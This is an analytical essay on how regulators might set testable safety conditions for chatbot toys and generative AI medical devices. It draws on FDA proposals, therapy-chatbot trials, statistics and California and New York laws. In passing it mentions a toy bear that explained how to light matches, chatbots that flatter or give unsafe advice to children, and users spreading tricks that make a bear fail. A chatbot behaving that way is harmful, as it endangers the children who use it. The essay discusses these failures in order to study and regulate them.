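In an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, the FDA acknowledged that "it may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input" (quoted in DHInsights, *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices*, 2026). The paper suggests testing these devices somewhat as medical schools test doctors, starting with an exam that covers clinical knowledge, analysis, safety behavior, communication and the ability to cope with different patients.

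The company would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options ranging from old patient records to a new clinical study. In a "shadow deployment", the device runs alongside real care without affecting it. A toy company could similarly have a child talk with a trained adult while the bear's software drafts replies that the child never hears. The drafts would respond to a real child's words, but the conversation would follow the adult's replies rather than the bear's.

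The FDA is considering whether to compare a device with a median clinician or with the consensus of a panel. Either would give medical chatbots a clearer standard of comparison than toys have, since nobody has defined the median companion for a 5-year-old. But passing an exam, like passing a road test, is weaker evidence of competence for software than for a person.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that sample sizes remain unsettled, which is much of the problem for a chatbot. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has endorsed this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. The implant studies suggest that the reluctance is wise, since a company has less reason to finish a study once its product is on sale.

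FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* proposes no rules and doesn't address whether the agency would need new legal powers. Patients, doctors and companies sent hundreds of comments, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says formal policy could still be months or years away.

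### How chatbots avoid review

After the discussion paper came out, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorized any device that uses generative AI. The agency seems not to have authorized one since, as of early December 2026. In *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, a page from the maker of a mental health app, Moen (2026) counts 1,614 AI devices on the agency's list in September and says none is a generative product for a mental health condition.

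The answer depends partly on what counts as a generative device. At a 2024 meeting, the FDA counted a device as generative only if generative AI was integral to its output or function. According to Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes*, the agency cleared a device from UpDoc that uses an AI voice agent to communicate with patients, but the agent has a limited role.

A few products are in use without authorization through an FDA pilot program called TEMPO. Under the pilot, the FDA can choose not to enforce the approval requirement while companies collect data from real patients. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy in phone calls with an AI voice agent. The FDA's *TEMPO Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions* limits this exception to care under a particular Medicare payment program and says the agency expects companies to seek authorization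 eventually.

Most chatbots that people use for emotional support avoid review in a simpler way. A product is a medical device only if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, or to affect the body in certain ways. Federal law excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The FDA also does not apply its device requirements to many low-risk "general wellness" products, and recently loosened some of the limits on this exemption.

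A company can therefore avoid having to produce clinical evidence by promising less. Claiming that a chatbot "treats depression" makes it a device, while claiming that it "helps you manage stress" may not, even if the software is identical and some of the same depressed people use it. At the 2025 meeting, Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI defended the exemption for the company's app Ash, arguing that well-designed wellness chatbots offer real benefits at low risk and tell users that they can't diagnose anything. Zuckerman replied, in effect, that vulnerable users can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Zuckerman's argument is stronger, because a disclaimer doesn't change who uses the app.

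### Trials of therapy chatbots

The best-known randomized trial of a generative therapy chatbot tested Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College trained on dialogues that experts wrote for it. Earlier versions, trained on online support forums and therapy transcripts, gave unsafe or ineffective replies. Heinz and colleagues published the trial in 2025, and Xi (2026) summarizes it in *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*.

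The researchers recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. They gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Among participants with depression, average scores on a 27-point scale fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. Anxiety and eating disorder symptoms also improved more with the chatbot.

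These are large improvements, but people on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from Therabot's therapy and how much would have come from any friendly app. According to Innolitics, Limbic published a randomized, double-blind study in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. Blinding reduces the influence of participants' expectations, but a blinded trial can still be too small to find rare harms.

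The Therabot trial tested a chatbot supervised by staff. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the project, told the FDA's advisers that staff monitored every message in near real time. They stepped in 15 times over participants' safety and 13 times to correct the chatbot's replies, such as medical advice. At that rate of 28 interventions for 106 users, 100,000 users would need about 26,000. A version sold without the staff would differ from what was tested and would probably be more dangerous.

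Even a perfectly supervised trial of this size could say little about rare harm. Researchers usually plan a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. For an average improvement of d standard deviations, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = 15.7 / d²

Therabot's effect on depression was about 0.85 standard deviations, so 22 people per group would be enough to detect it. For a rare event that happens to a fraction p₁ of one group and p₂ of the other, the number is about

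n = 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

If one participant in 1,000 would attempt suicide during the trial without a chatbot, and the chatbot doubled that rate, researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group to detect the difference. That is roughly a thousand times as many as they need to detect the benefit. Even if none of Therabot's 106 users had suffered a particular serious harm, the true rate of that harm could still be nearly 3%, by the rule of three.

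A company can run millions of simulated conversations to look for rare bad replies, but only a study of people can show how those replies, or months of pleasant replies, affect users.

### Approving updates in advance

A chatbot could pass a trial and change the next month, when its supplier releases a new model. Device companies normally need fresh permission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A **predetermined change control plan** lets them request that permission in advance. The plan describes the changes a company intends to make, the tests each new version must pass, and the likely effects on benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the company can make changes that fit it without applying again. According to Covington, the agency accepted such plans as early as 2020, before Congress had explicitly authorized them.

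A plan for the talking bear might let the company switch to a newer version of the same supplier's model under these conditions:

- The new version completes 4.7 million fresh test conversations with no more than one serious failure.
- It handles 30,000 conversations with distressed children without a serious failure.
- The bear still ends every conversation after ten minutes.

If the company wanted to sell the bear for 3-year-olds or allow hour-long conversations, it would need a new approval, because the evidence covers neither. The FDA has asked how manufacturers should detect updates to models they rent from other companies, and has suggested contracts and technical controls as possible answers.

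The discussion paper offers another idea that would help toy makers. The supplier of a language model could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about it, and any company that built a device on the model could refer to that file in its application. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this in MedTech Dive to the way a maker of gel capsules can tell the agency what is in them without telling the drug company. A toy regulator could learn more about the bear's model this way than the bear's maker knows, though the maker would still have to test the finished product.

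### A toy that treats nothing

The FDA can accept a therapy chatbot that sometimes fails, because untreated depression also harms people. A talking teddy bear doesn't treat an illness, so a child who goes without one isn't left with an untreated illness. If the test counts only health benefits, almost any probable injury outweighs them, and no chatbot toy could pass.

The approvals of cosmetic implants suggest how a regulator could weigh the benefits of a product that doesn't treat a disease. The FDA considered women's satisfaction with their implants, and in 2011 it concluded that the benefits and risks were well enough understood "for women to make informed decisions about their use". But this reasoning assumes that an adult is accepting a risk to her own body. The agency doubted that some 21-year-olds were mature enough to do so, and the bear's users are 5-year-olds. A toy regulator could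 count fun and learning as benefits if the company measured them, but it would still need a firm limit on serious failures, because the children can't consent to the risk.

Toys also have no prescriber. Many safeguards the FDA's advisers proposed, such as checking a patient's diagnosis or reviewing data from the device, depend on a clinician. Parents could do some of this work if the bear sent them alerts, but Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association told the committee that people often ignore frequent alerts.

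A toy law's requirements should not depend on what a company claims about its product, because companies would then label their toys "for entertainment only" to avoid them. California's ban mostly avoids this problem because it covers toys based on what their chatbots can do. A condition for lifting the ban could keep that definition and also require companies to name the users and conditions of use, as device law does.

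It could also borrow conditional approval, if the conditions are enforceable. A regulator might let the company sell the bear for two years while it follows 2,000 children, and permission would lapse automatically if the company lost track of more than a fifth of them. Mentor faced no such deadline, and its implants stayed on sale even though it had three-year data for only 21% of the women in its large study.

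## The objection that safety can never be shown

Silicone implants returned to general sale because companies eventually produced enough evidence. A skeptic could object that nobody will ever produce enough for a product that accepts anything a child says. KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns* describes the coalition that wrote to Amazon and eBay as wanting chatbot toys off sale until they are "proven safe". The objection to such a demand is short:

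1. One bad conversation can show that a product is unsafe.
2. No number of good conversations can show that it is safe.
3. So a ban that lasts until the product is proven safe can never end.

This argument works if "safe" means that the product will never cause harm, but not if it means that serious failures in a stated use are rarer than a stated rate.

### White swans and polite bears

The philosopher Karl Popper built a theory of science on the fact that universal claims can be refuted but not proven. "All swans are white" covers swans that nobody has seen, so no number of white swans can prove it, but a single black one refutes it. Similarly, a million polite conversations can't prove the claim "This bear never explains how to light a match", but one transcript in which the bear explains it would refute the claim.

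Popper held that a theory is scientific only if evidence could prove it wrong. In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot contrast two of his examples. Einstein's relativity made predictions that an experiment could contradict, while supporters of Freudian analysis could fit any observation to it.

By this standard, the claim that the bear never explains matches is acceptable, because a transcript could refute it. Nobody can refute the claim that the bear is unsafe, if that means at least one possible conversation is bad. However long testers search without finding one, a critic can say that they haven't looked in the right place.

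### Why demands for safeguards only grow

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, found the same problem in computer security. A break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because an attack may still come. Suppose an expert says that every secure password has more than six characters. To refute this, somebody would have to produce a password of six or fewer characters and show that it is secure, which nobody can do. Herley used a six-character password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, but the expert could reply that the attack hasn't happened yet.

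It follows that no observation can show that a safeguard is unnecessary. A new attack can justify adding one, but years without an attack can't justify removing it, so the list of demands can only "ratchet upward". A toy regulator could easily end up in this position, requiring a filter because of Kumma's answers about matches, then a time limit because of long conversations, then a second model to check the first, then alerts to parents. Even if no child came to harm, that wouldn't show any of these was unnecessary.

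The list can also become impossible to satisfy. Common advice is to use a different strong password for every account. Herley cites a calculation that doing this for 100 accounts means remembering 4,525 random bits, which is like memorizing the first 1,362 places of pi. Each rule protects against a real danger, so it is easy to miss that people can't follow all of them. A law on toys would have the same problem if it required the maker to delete every recording immediately, for privacy, and also to review past conversations for missed distress.

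Herley's partial remedy is to state the conditions under which a safeguard should make a visible difference. When failures are rare, the choice of conditions greatly affects how much testing is needed. If a second model halved the bear's failure rate from two per million conversations to one, testers would need about 23.5 million conversations with it, and as many without it, for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the maker instead claimed that the second model halved failures with distressed children from 2% to 1%, about 2,300 conversations with it and 2,300 without it would be enough.

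In IEEE's *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness* (2017), Herley suggests checking any such policy by describing the evidence that would convince you you were wrong. Legislators could do this for each safeguard they require by writing down the test result that would lead them to drop it.

### Where the argument breaks down

The company behind the talking bear promises no more than one serious failure per million conversations. That permits up to 73 a year across 100,000 bears, so one bad conversation doesn't refute the claim. Ten serious failures in 3 million test conversations would be strong evidence against it, because a bear that only just met the threshold would do that badly in about one test in 900. A single failure would also be strong evidence against it if the test covered only 100 randomly chosen conversations.

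Good conversations can also support this claim. Three million without a serious failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in a million, as long as they resembled expected use. No test can prove or refute a rate with certainty, because a very safe bear could fail repeatedly by chance and a dangerous one could pass. Testers therefore agree in advance how unlikely a result must be before they treat it as decisive. The evidence for nearly every medicine on sale relies on the same kind of threshold, so an objection to it here would apply to those medicines too.

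A company can prove that a scripted doll will never say anything unsafe by having a reviewer read every line. Such a proof still depends on assumptions, as Herley says of formal proofs in computer security. The reviewer has to assume that nobody can replace the script.

Herley's paper is sometimes a better argument against a product's critics than against its maker. It shows that nobody can refute a claim that a safeguard is *necessary*, but evidence can refute a claim that a set of measures is *sufficient*. A finding of safety is a claim of sufficiency. For example, if a regulator says that a bear that passes its test will have no more than about 73 serious failures in its first year, observing 200 that year would refute the claim.

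A ban that lasts "until proven safe" is therefore endless only if the law requires proof that an open-ended product will never fail.

### Testing "no worse than"

The company also promises that the bear is at least as safe as a chatbot on the family tablet. It could test both and look for a statistically significant difference, but a poor test would help the company because it could miss a real difference. Suppose it runs 100 conversations about a child's distress with each product. The chatbot mishandles 10 and the bear 15, counting poor replies as well as serious failures. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the bear could still plausibly be 14 percentage points worse.

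A **non-inferiority test** avoids this problem. It is designed to show that one option is not worse than another by more than a margin fixed beforehand. Medical researchers use it when, for example, a new treatment is easier to take than the old one and only needs to work about as well. They start by assuming that the new treatment is worse by at least the margin, and they need enough data to reject that assumption. A small study usually can't provide enough, so the company has a reason to run a large one.

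Suppose the regulator sets a margin m of 2 percentage points, and both products really mishandle 10% of these conversations. For an 80% chance of passing, the number of conversations needed with each product is about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / m²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. This comes to about 3,500. If the company ran 3,600 with each, the test could turn out in any of these ways:

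| Tablet mishandles | Bear mishandles | Plausible range for the difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.3% | From 1.1 points better to 1.7 points worse | The bear passes |
| 10% | 11.5% | From 0.1 to 2.9 points worse | The bear doesn't pass, but might be within the margin |
| 10% | 14% | From 2.5 to 5.5 points worse | The bear is worse than the margin allows |

Before seeing the result, the regulator has to decide how many extra mishandled conversations it will accept. Otherwise, the company could see an 11.5% result and choose a margin of 3 points so that the bear passes. With 36,500 distressed conversations a year, a margin of 2 points would allow 730 extra mishandled ones, which is a lot to accept for a toy.

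Careless grading can still help a bad product pass. If the grader notices only a fifth of the mishandled conversations, true rates of 10% and 14% look like 2% and 2.8%, and the bear seems well within the margin. Testers would have to measure the grader's miss rate here too.

### Impossible, empty and vague conditions

People may call an exit condition unworkable for three reasons, and each needs a different fix. Legislators have to loosen an **impossible** condition, which no product could meet, and tighten an **empty** one, which no product could fail. If the condition is **vague**, so that the decider could say yes or no on the same evidence, they have to make it more precise.

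Legislators can check for these faults by describing one imaginary set of test results that would end the ban and another that would keep it in place. The condition is impossible if they can't describe a passing result, empty if they can't describe a failing one, and vague if they disagree about whether the same result passes.

| Condition | Can an open-ended product pass? | Can it fail? | Main fault |
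|---|---|---|---|
| "Not foreseeably capable" of harm | Not if "capable" means "could ever" | Yes | Impossible if read literally, vague otherwise |
| "Broad scientific consensus" | Yes | Yes | Vague |
| "Reasonable assurance" | Yes | Yes | Vague wording, which rules and past decisions narrow |
| No more than one serious failure per million conversations | Yes | Yes | None, if the law also specifies the test |

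Herley finds that defining insecurity by what *can* happen instead of what *will* doesn't help, because nobody can observe that something cannot happen. A court could soften the phrase "not foreseeably capable" in California's AB 1064 by asking whether a careful manufacturer would have expected the harm. An open-ended product could then pass, but the court would still have to decide how likely a harm must be before a manufacturer should expect it.

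The Statement on Superintelligence asks for broad scientific consensus without defining which scientists count or how many of them have to agree. In 2003, an FDA panel voted 9 to 6 in favor of Inamed's silicone implants, which is a majority but hardly a consensus. An open letter may not need the precision of a statute, but a legislature that copied the phrase would need to specify which body decides, what question it must answer, and what majority is required.

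The FDA used the equally vague-sounding standard of "reasonable assurance" to reject silicone implants in 1992 and approve them in 2006. Manufacturers know what counts as valid evidence and can study earlier decisions. A new toy regulator could borrow the phrase but would have no earlier decisions to guide it.

A numerical threshold can have any of the three faults. A limit of zero failures is impossible for an open-ended product to meet with certainty. A limit of one serious failure in every two conversations is practically empty, because almost any product would meet it. A limit of one in a million is also nearly empty if the company can choose easy test conversations, and it is vague if nobody has defined a serious failure.

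Amazon's new policy is an example of a vague condition. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) quotes the company as saying that brands must be "pre-approved" and meet additional safety and privacy requirements, but the company's statement doesn't describe those requirements. Rachel Franz of Fairplay complained that it was unclear how Amazon would approve toys in future, and asked for a transparent process with child development experts.

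The coalition's condition has a similar gap. *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop, Says Global Coalition* (Verghese, 2026) reports that the coalition wants independent testing to cover psychological, developmental and privacy harms as well as physical safety. The list of hazards is good, but the press release doesn't give a pass mark for any of them.

### "Robust guardrails"

Toy makers' assurances can be as hard to refute as critics' warnings. A company that advertises "robust guardrails" without saying how often they fail can repeat the phrase after any incident. When Kumma returned to sale, FoloToy said it had completed a "rigorous review" and strengthened its safeguards, but gave no failure rate or pass mark.

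FoloToy's *Building AI Toys for Families* describes the original problem as the bear's responses to "certain edge-case prompts". Some of PIRG's questions were unusual. But if a company can call a conversation an edge case after it goes badly, nobody can refute the claim that its toy is safe in normal use. Herley and van Oorschot give the example of someone who insists that no true Scotsman puts sugar in porridge, and can dismiss any Scotsman who does as not a true one. A company can avoid this problem by describing expected use before the test.

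FoloToy also cites PIRG's remark that Kumma was "better behaved" in the retest as "meaningful external validation". The retest was meaningful in one respect, since Kumma could have failed it, as Alilo's bunny failed its own.

The retest of Kumma is good evidence that FoloToy had fixed, or at least greatly reduced, the failures PIRG looked for. It doesn't show how often the bear fails in general. Even if PIRG had held 50 randomly chosen conversations without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been about 6%. The retest also doesn't cover later versions. The trial lawyer Pendley (2026) argues in *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday* for a new evaluation whenever a maker changes its AI provider or filters.

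FoloToy's claim that users can't modify its protections is easier to check. Kumma's owners could switch models through a web page in 2025, so an engineer could look for any setting that still weakens the protections.

Critics and politicians have asked for more evidence of this kind. A letter to toy companies published by Fairplay (2026) says they disclose too little about their models, testing and guardrails. In December 2025, a letter released by Senator Blackburn's office asked toy makers whether they had commissioned independent tests and requested any results. Those results would be much more useful if the makers also disclosed how they chose the test conversations and what result would have stopped them from selling the toy.

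### Users outside the sample

A skeptic can accept that a rate is testable and still object that it holds only for the kinds of use testers sampled. Some use will fall outside that sample. The bear may constantly misunderstand a child with a rare speech disorder, or an older brother may spend an evening trying to make it say something obscene.

A deliberate user can also change how other people use the product. Suppose someone posts a video of a trick that makes the bear fail half the time, and soon one conversation in 10,000 uses it. That would add 3,650 serious failures a year, 50 times the company's allowance, even though the original test was sound.

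One reply is that every safety claim has limits. Waymo's crash record covers only the places where its cars have driven, and toy laboratories test for foreseeable abuse, not everything a child could do. If a product had to be tested in every possible use before anyone could call it safe, hardly anything could be sold. The problem is worse for chatbots, though, because testers can't rank conversations by severity the way they can rank pulls on a teddy bear's eye, and a trick that works on one talking bear will probably work on every other bear of the same kind.

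The company can test the product separately for some unusual users, as it would for distressed children. This works for groups that somebody has thought of, if the company can find enough realistic conversations. The regulator can also give less weight to some failures that users cause deliberately. A teenager who spends an hour getting a toy bear to swear hasn't been harmed much, although a 5-year-old in the same room might use the same trick to ask a more dangerous question.

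Hiring people to attack the bear would help too, but it wouldn't measure how often the bear fails in ordinary use. If 20 skilled testers each spent ten hours on it and none succeeded, up to about 14% of similar people might still succeed. Once the bear is on sale, any one of them could make a successful attack public by posting a video.

A script remains the better defense against harmful content. For a bear with a free-running model, the company can't estimate before sale how often people will use a trick that nobody has invented yet, but it can show how quickly it would detect one and switch off the affected bears. That speed matters because, at ten extra failures a day, the trick in the video would use up the year's allowance in about a week.

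## The objection that a safety condition amounts to a ban

A company could agree that a safety claim is testable and still object that no product on the market would pass the test. California's governor vetoed a chatbot bill in October 2025 on roughly these grounds.

### "Not foreseeably capable" of harm

The bill, AB 1064, covered companion chatbots in general, not just toys. An operator could not "make a companion chatbot available to a child" under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of six kinds of behavior. The California Assembly's analysis, *Governor's Veto AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), lists them:

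- encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drinking, drug use or disordered eating
- offering therapy without a professional's direct supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help
- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law
- sexually explicit interactions
- putting the child's beliefs or wishes ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety
- putting engagement ahead of these safeguards

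The bill passed the Senate by 31 votes to 6 and the Assembly by 60 to 8. A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) argued that it would in effect ban everyone under 18 from general-purpose AI. In the coalition's best example, a chatbot gives ordinary weight loss tips to a teenager who has an eating disorder but hasn't mentioned it. Any operator can foresee that this will eventually happen. The coalition also asked how a chatbot that must put accuracy ahead of a child's beliefs should answer a 7-year-old who asks whether Santa is real.

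Governor Gavin Newsom supported the aims of AB 1064 but vetoed it, writing that its broad restrictions might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He argued that adolescents need to learn to use AI safely. He signed a milder bill, SB 243, which requires companies to have a protocol for suicidal users and to remind minors every three hours to take a break. According to *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025), some of the trade groups that fought AB 1064 had come to support SB 243 as an alternative.

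Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1064, replied that it targeted chatbots' most harmful characteristics and would still have allowed educational tools. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media, the bill's sponsor, said the group needed to understand the governor's concerns better. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* reported both responses and noted that Newsom's office did not answer a request for comment. In Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), the group's founder, James Steyer, blamed the veto on pressure from technology companies. Such pressure may explain the veto, but it doesn't show whether any chatbot could have met the condition.

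Whether the safety condition amounts to a ban depends on the chatbot. The bill defined a companion chatbot as one that remembers users to personalize the conversation, asks unprompted questions about their emotions, and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. A homework tutor that forgot each child between sessions and never asked about feelings would have fallen outside the bill, so Bauer-Kahan was right about educational tools of that kind. But read literally, the bill would have banned offering minors any companion built on a general language model, since its maker can't rule out a harmful reply. ChatGPT fell between these two cases. The Assembly's analysis counted general-purpose chatbots that simulate a lasting relationship as companions, so OpenAI would have had to remove the features that simulate one for minors or exclude minors altogether.

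### California's second attempt

In early 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI proposed a ballot measure on children's chatbot safety, but halted it after other child safety groups criticized its content and the process. Legislators built on the measure's framework in SB 1119, which Newsom signed on September 10. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reported that OpenAI supported the new law.

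*SB 1119 (Padilla)* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) describes the bill as it stood in June. A company would have to assess the risks its chatbot poses to children, take reasonable measures to reduce them, and undergo yearly independent audits. By default, a child could talk to the chatbot for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day. The Assembly amended the bill twice in August, according to *CA SB1119* (LegiScan, 2026), but news reports of the signed law still describe risk assessments, audits and time limits.

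Unlike AB 1064, which regulated what the chatbot might do, SB 1119 mostly regulates what the company does. Under the June text, a chatbot that sometimes failed could stay available if its maker had reasonably reduced the risk. This avoided a ban, but the text set no maximum failure rate. The attorney general could supply part of the missing standard in the audit rules, which the June text required by January 1, 2028.

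Newsom signed the ban on chatbot toys the same day he signed SB 1119, so he accepted the result for toys that he had feared for chatbots in general. The two decisions are compatible because a 16-year-old who loses access to a chatbot may lose a useful tutor, while a 5-year-old who can't have a talking bear still has ordinary toys.

A third law signed that day drew the same objection as AB 1064. It requires social media companies either to stop offering "addictive" features to users under 16 or to keep those users off their platforms. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the law defined these features so broadly that it would amount to a full ban. Autoplay and infinite scroll are easy to turn off, so the argument depends on what else the definition covers.

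### New York's twelve forbidden features

New York chose a stricter approach. On October 28, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that takes effect on January 1, 2027. It forbids companies to provide chatbots with any of twelve "unsafe" features to users under 18. The text, New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), covers almost any generative AI system that holds a conversation. Its list includes:

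- suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has human emotions
- implying a personal or professional relationship with the user
- giving personal opinions or making emotional appeals
- flattery
- raising the user's emotions unprompted
- using health or personal information from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours ago
- facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse
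- encouraging secrecy or isolation

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation. The law doesn't state a permitted failure rate, and a feature counts as unsafe if it produces such output "at any point" in an interaction.

The Business Council, a New York employers' group, had opposed the bill in May. It argued in a memo, *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026), that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools. The legislature's later amendments answered some of the objections.

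| Objection from the Business Council | The signed law |
|---|---|
| Chatbots couldn't say "I", "my" or "me" | The legislature dropped this rule |
| Individuals could sue for punitive damages | The legislature dropped this right |
| A tutor couldn't say "I think you did a great job on that answer" | This could still count as an opinion or flattery |
| The twelve-hour limit on memory would impair useful functions | The limit remains |
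| Educational tools have no exemption | They still have none by name, but there is one for research and technical assistance |
| Companies would have to check every user's age, including adults' | The age checks remain |

The research exemption applies only if the chatbot "is unable to respond" on other topics, which a company can't prove for a general language model. The rule on flattery also became stricter. The signed law prohibits flattery itself, whereas the January version, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), prohibited putting flattery ahead of the user's safety.

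In July, CCIA (2026) asked Hochul to veto what it called a "technology-banning framework", warning that minors might turn to foreign or underground companions that New York can't regulate. Its letter quoted some wording that the legislature had already changed, but the warning applies to the signed law too. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, said the law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins", according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

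The law's supporters want to keep companion chatbots away from minors, so for those products they would not regard a ban as a defect. Senator Kristen Gonzalez, the Senate sponsor, headlined a February announcement *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee* (2026). Steyer argued in the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots* that nobody under 18 should use unsafe companions. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) explains why the law also covers general-purpose chatbots. A child may start with homework, move on to personal problems, and then treat the replies as advice from a trusted friend. This is a good reason to regulate ChatGPT's behavior with children, but a weaker reason to stop a tutor from praising a correct answer.

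The legislature passed the bill unanimously, according to The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigned for it. The law takes effect in less than a month, and it is too early to know whether companies will redesign their chatbots or exclude minors. Exclusion may be easier, since a company that has checked a user's age can offer all twelve features to adults.

The law has no end date, so it would still apply to the talking bear after New York's toy ban expires in 2032. A bear that says "I'm so happy you're home!" suggests that it has human emotions. Its maker would have to sell a teddy bear that never talks as if it were alive, or use scripted lines, which the law doesn't cover because it applies only to generative AI.

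### When a condition is a ban

A **de facto ban** is a condition that allows a product in principle but that no maker can meet at a cost, and within a time, that would leave a business worth running. Five questions help to identify one:

1. Could any existing product pass?
2. What would it cost to find out and, if necessary, to improve the product?
3. How soon could a company get an answer?
4. Who decides, and can the company find out beforehand what will satisfy them?
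5. Has anyone passed?

A new safety condition may have no successful applicants because nobody has had time to apply. If there are still none after ten years, that is much stronger evidence that the condition amounts to a ban.

A condition that is a manageable expense for one company can amount to a ban for another. Suppose, using invented prices, that the talking bear's maker pays 5 cents to run and grade each of 3 million test conversations, or $150,000. A two-year study of 2,000 children at $1,000 each adds $2 million. Spread over 100,000 bears, the evidence costs $21.50 per bear. A company that expects to sell only 5,000 bears would have to recover $430 from each, more than twice what PIRG paid for any of the toys it tested in 2025. A legislature could reduce the problem by letting small companies share a study, provided their toys are similar enough for the results to apply.

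Judged by these questions, AB 1064 would probably have been a de facto ban on companions that use a general language model, unless courts had read "foreseeably" generously. SB 1119 isn't a ban, because companies can assess risks and hire auditors now. Whether New York's law amounts to a ban on general chatbots depends largely on how strictly the attorney general enforces it, because a company can reliably delete old personal information but can't guarantee that a language model will never flatter anyone.

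Three older conditions have had time to produce results.

### Wisconsin's search for a clean mine

In April 1998, Wisconsin enacted a law that supporters called "Prove It First". It concerned mines in sulfide ore, which can release acid and toxic metals into water once mining exposes it to air. Under 1997 Wisconsin Act 171, the state's Department of Natural Resources could not permit such a mine until it had verified that one such mine in the United States or Canada had operated for at least ten years without polluting groundwater or surface water, and that one had been closed for at least ten years without doing so. The two could be different mines. A settlement that required a cleanup or a fine counted as proof of pollution, even if the company admitted nothing.

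The condition was specific, and a mine could in principle have met it. But a company that had no suitable example and decided to create one would have had to build a mine outside Wisconsin, operate it for ten years, and wait another ten after closing it.

No company ever obtained a permit by meeting the condition. The main test was a proposed zinc and copper mine near Crandon. Its developer offered three existing mines as examples, but the department never made a final finding that they qualified. In October 2003, two Native American tribes that opposed the project bought the site for $16.5 million and ended the application.

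The legislature repealed the law in 2017 Wisconsin Act 134, which Governor Scott Walker signed in December 2017 and took effect in July 2018. Supporters of the repeal argued that modern mines could protect water and would bring jobs. They didn't need to produce the two examples, because a legislature can remove a condition that nobody has met. Although companies were exploring, no new sulfide mine had opened in the state by 2025, so the law was probably not the only obstacle.

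The condition also required evidence that was only partly relevant. A mine's clean record in dry Arizona is weak evidence that a mine beside a Wisconsin wetland would be safe, and the proposed mine might have been safe even if older ones had leaked. An equivalent rule for toys would let the bear's company apply only after some other chatbot toy had spent ten years in homes without causing harm, and that record would still be weak evidence about the bear.

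### California's fifty-year wait for nuclear waste disposal

California's condition for new nuclear plants has lasted much longer. Since 1976, section 25524.2 of the state's Public Resources Code has barred new plants until the California Energy Commission finds that a "demonstrated technology or means" exists for the permanent disposal of high-level nuclear waste, and that the federal government has approved it. The disposal site doesn't have to be open yet. The commission must report its finding to the legislature, which has time to reject it.

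In 1978 the commission concluded that no such technology existed. Two utilities challenged the law, arguing that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the law because it accepted that California's purpose was economic. Without a place to send their waste, plants might run out of storage and have to shut down, leaving customers with the bill. The Court said a moratorium based on safety concerns would have intruded on federal authority.

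By 2026, the ban had been in place for fifty years, and its condition was still unmet. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada for a permanent repository in 2002, but the federal government abandoned the project about eight years later and still has no permanent site for high-level waste from power plants. A 2025 California bill, AB 305, proposed exempting small modular reactors from the ban, but it did not become law that year.

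This condition is a de facto ban by all five questions, whatever legislators intended. A reactor company can design a safer plant but can't approve a national waste repository, so it can't satisfy the condition by spending more on its own product. The ban may not have prevented much construction, though, because American utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades after 1978, even in states without such a law. California's law also exempted plants already under way, including Diablo Canyon, which has supplied the state with electricity since the 1980s and made the ban easier to tolerate.

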